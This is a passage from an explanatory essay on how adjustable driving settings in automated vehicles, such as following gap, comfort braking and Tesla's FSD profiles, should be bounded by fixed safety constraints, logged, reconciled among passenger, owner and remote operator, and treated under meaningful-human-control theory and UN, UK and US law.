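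Everyday settings, such as following distance, need a separate answer. A car will rarely, if ever, face a choice in which each option is certain to kill someone, and its estimates at that moment would be poor, but it follows another vehicle on almost every trip. A shorter gap slightly raises the risk of a collision each time, and across a fleet those small increases can add up to more harm than any rule for dilemmas prevents. However, people can also feel the gap, change their minds about it and have good reasons to prefer different gaps, for instance because they get carsick. Gogoll and Müller's reasoning justifies one rule for everyone only where a setting moves risk onto others, so it gives no reason to standardise how softly a car brakes for a red light detected well in advance.

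### A floor under the settings

A planner can separate the two kinds of choice by applying fixed constraints before the user's preferences. The constraints cover traffic law and a maximum risk to people outside the car, and nobody in the cabin can edit them. At the junction, going has a risk of 0.4, so a ceiling of 0.1 rules it out. The user's weight then determines whether the car stops or edges forward, and it edges forward at every weight from 0 to 62.5. Without the ceiling, it would have gone at any weight below 9.375. A rulebook gives the same protection when the passenger's preferences rank below all the safety rules.

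Each adjustable setting also needs a range. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, sets minimum following gaps that increase with speed and reach 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. A driver may want a longer gap, but a "sport" preset of 1.0 seconds, like the one in the German simulator study, would be shorter than the minimum at that speed.

Limits on users' choices must cover combinations of settings as well as each setting separately, because two permitted values can be dangerous together. Suppose a car follows another at 90 km/h and reacts in half a second when the one in front brakes at 7 m/s². With a gap of one second, the car stops in time if it brakes equally hard. With a gap of two seconds, it can brake at 4 m/s² and still stop with 4 metres to spare. If the passenger chooses the one-second gap and the comfort setting limits braking to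 4 m/s², the car crashes. Engineers can prevent this by testing combinations, and above all by ensuring that a comfort setting never limits emergency braking.

A record of settings would show whether the ranges are right. For each change, it should include the old and new values, the time, who made the change and what the screen displayed about its effects. Tesla's public safety data aren't detailed enough for this. Its *Article 39* page, named after the EU provision on exemptions for new technology, breaks down fleet-wide crash rates by road type, period and whether FSD was in use, but not by the driver's speed setting. Regulators therefore can't use these rates to compare a margin of 10 percent with one of zero. Tesla also acknowledges that these studies don't control for traffic density, weather or time of day.

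Records of who was controlling what also matter after a crash, because without them the driver and the company could each blame the other. In July 2026, US investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden Tesla's Full Self-Driving system in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

### When passenger, owner and remote operator disagree

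A privately owned car may carry someone else's child, and a robotaxi has a passenger, a fleet owner and sometimes a remote operator. A simple rule for risk to others is to use the lowest limit set by anyone with a say. If the passenger asks for a slack of 0.1 at the junction and the owner allows 0.05, the car uses 0.05 and stops, because edging has a risk of 0.08. If the passenger asks for 0.02, the car uses 0.02. Under this rule, no one can loosen another person's limit, and the fixed ceiling still applies to everyone.

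Comfort and travel time mostly concern the passenger, so the passenger's choice can prevail there. The car should also show the passenger whose limit applied. A passenger who reads that the owner's setting made the car wait knows whom to ask and won't keep moving a slider that has no effect.

The lowest limit isn't always the safest for everyone, as when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin. A remote operator therefore needs to be able to override the passenger's and the owner's limits in an emergency, while staying within the fixed constraints and recording the reason. If the fixed constraints themselves keep the car from moving, for example because the only way out crosses a solid line, the company needs an exception, written in advance, that a trained person can invoke.

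### What responsibility requires besides a control

Having a control doesn't by itself make someone responsible for its effects. Suryana's (2026) Delft University of Technology dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, works out two conditions for meaningful human control. Tracking requires the vehicle's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing requires a meaningful link from the outcome to a person who can bear responsibility for it.

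Other people's reasons matter as well as the driver's. Suryana interviewed experts on automated vehicles and found that reasons depend on the context, that several often apply at once, and that they range from broad norms to split-second operation. His method for choosing a path past a cyclist evaluates each candidate path by the reasons of the people involved and includes a function for the balance between them. A car can therefore carry out the driver's setting perfectly and still fail at tracking if it ignores the cyclist's reasons.

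Tracing is harder to check. In Suryana's simulator experiments, driving data captured some aspects of tracking in particular events, but tracing could not be inferred from behaviour alone. A log can show that a driver chose the Mad Max profile and didn't brake, but not whether the driver understood what the car would do at the next crossing. Such understanding is unlikely, since Tesla's manual tells drivers never to predict where FSD will stop or continue through an intersection. That advice is prudent for someone supervising the car, but a driver who can't foresee what a profile will do has hardly chosen its trade-offs. It is fair to hold the driver responsible for failing to watch the road, but much of the responsibility for how Mad Max weighs speed against risk belongs to its designers.

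Suryana also defends, as a proposition for debate, the claim that drivers keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. "Only" seems too strong, because a driver who must reset the margin on every trip gets at least a brief reminder of their role. But if he is even partly right, a display that makes drivers feel safe may weaken the supervision that the maker's legal position depends on.

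### Legal duties

UN Regulation 171 covers driver-supervised systems such as Tesla's FSD. It requires the car to monitor the driver's attention, and the manufacturer to describe the system accurately and report on its safety. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, according to EVWire. Even so, ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argues that the approved functions appear to exceed what the next amendments to the regulation provide for.

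Regulation 157 lets the driver stop watching the road while the system is active, which makes the car's records more important. The car must store events such as activation, takeover requests and overrides, but it doesn't have to store the following gap the driver chose. An investigator might therefore know whether the driver or the system was in control, but not which gap was set.

The United Kingdom has the clearest division of responsibility. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and an authorised company is responsible instead. The car must drive safely and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. A setting that let users make the car speed would be unlikely to meet that standard. The government planned to implement the full system in the second half of 2027.

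American makers certify their own cars, and no federal standard defines which driving settings a user may have. NHTSA can demand information, require crash reports and seek a recall when it finds a defect, as it did with rolling stops. In a separate investigation of FSD in glare and fog, NHTSA wrote that it will consider whether the system gives drivers enough information to decide in real time when the system has exceeded its capability. That comes close to a duty to explain, but the agency applies it case by case and after crashes. States handle traffic offences. Since July 2026, California has let police send notices of violations by driverless cars to the manufacturer, because there is no driver to ticket.
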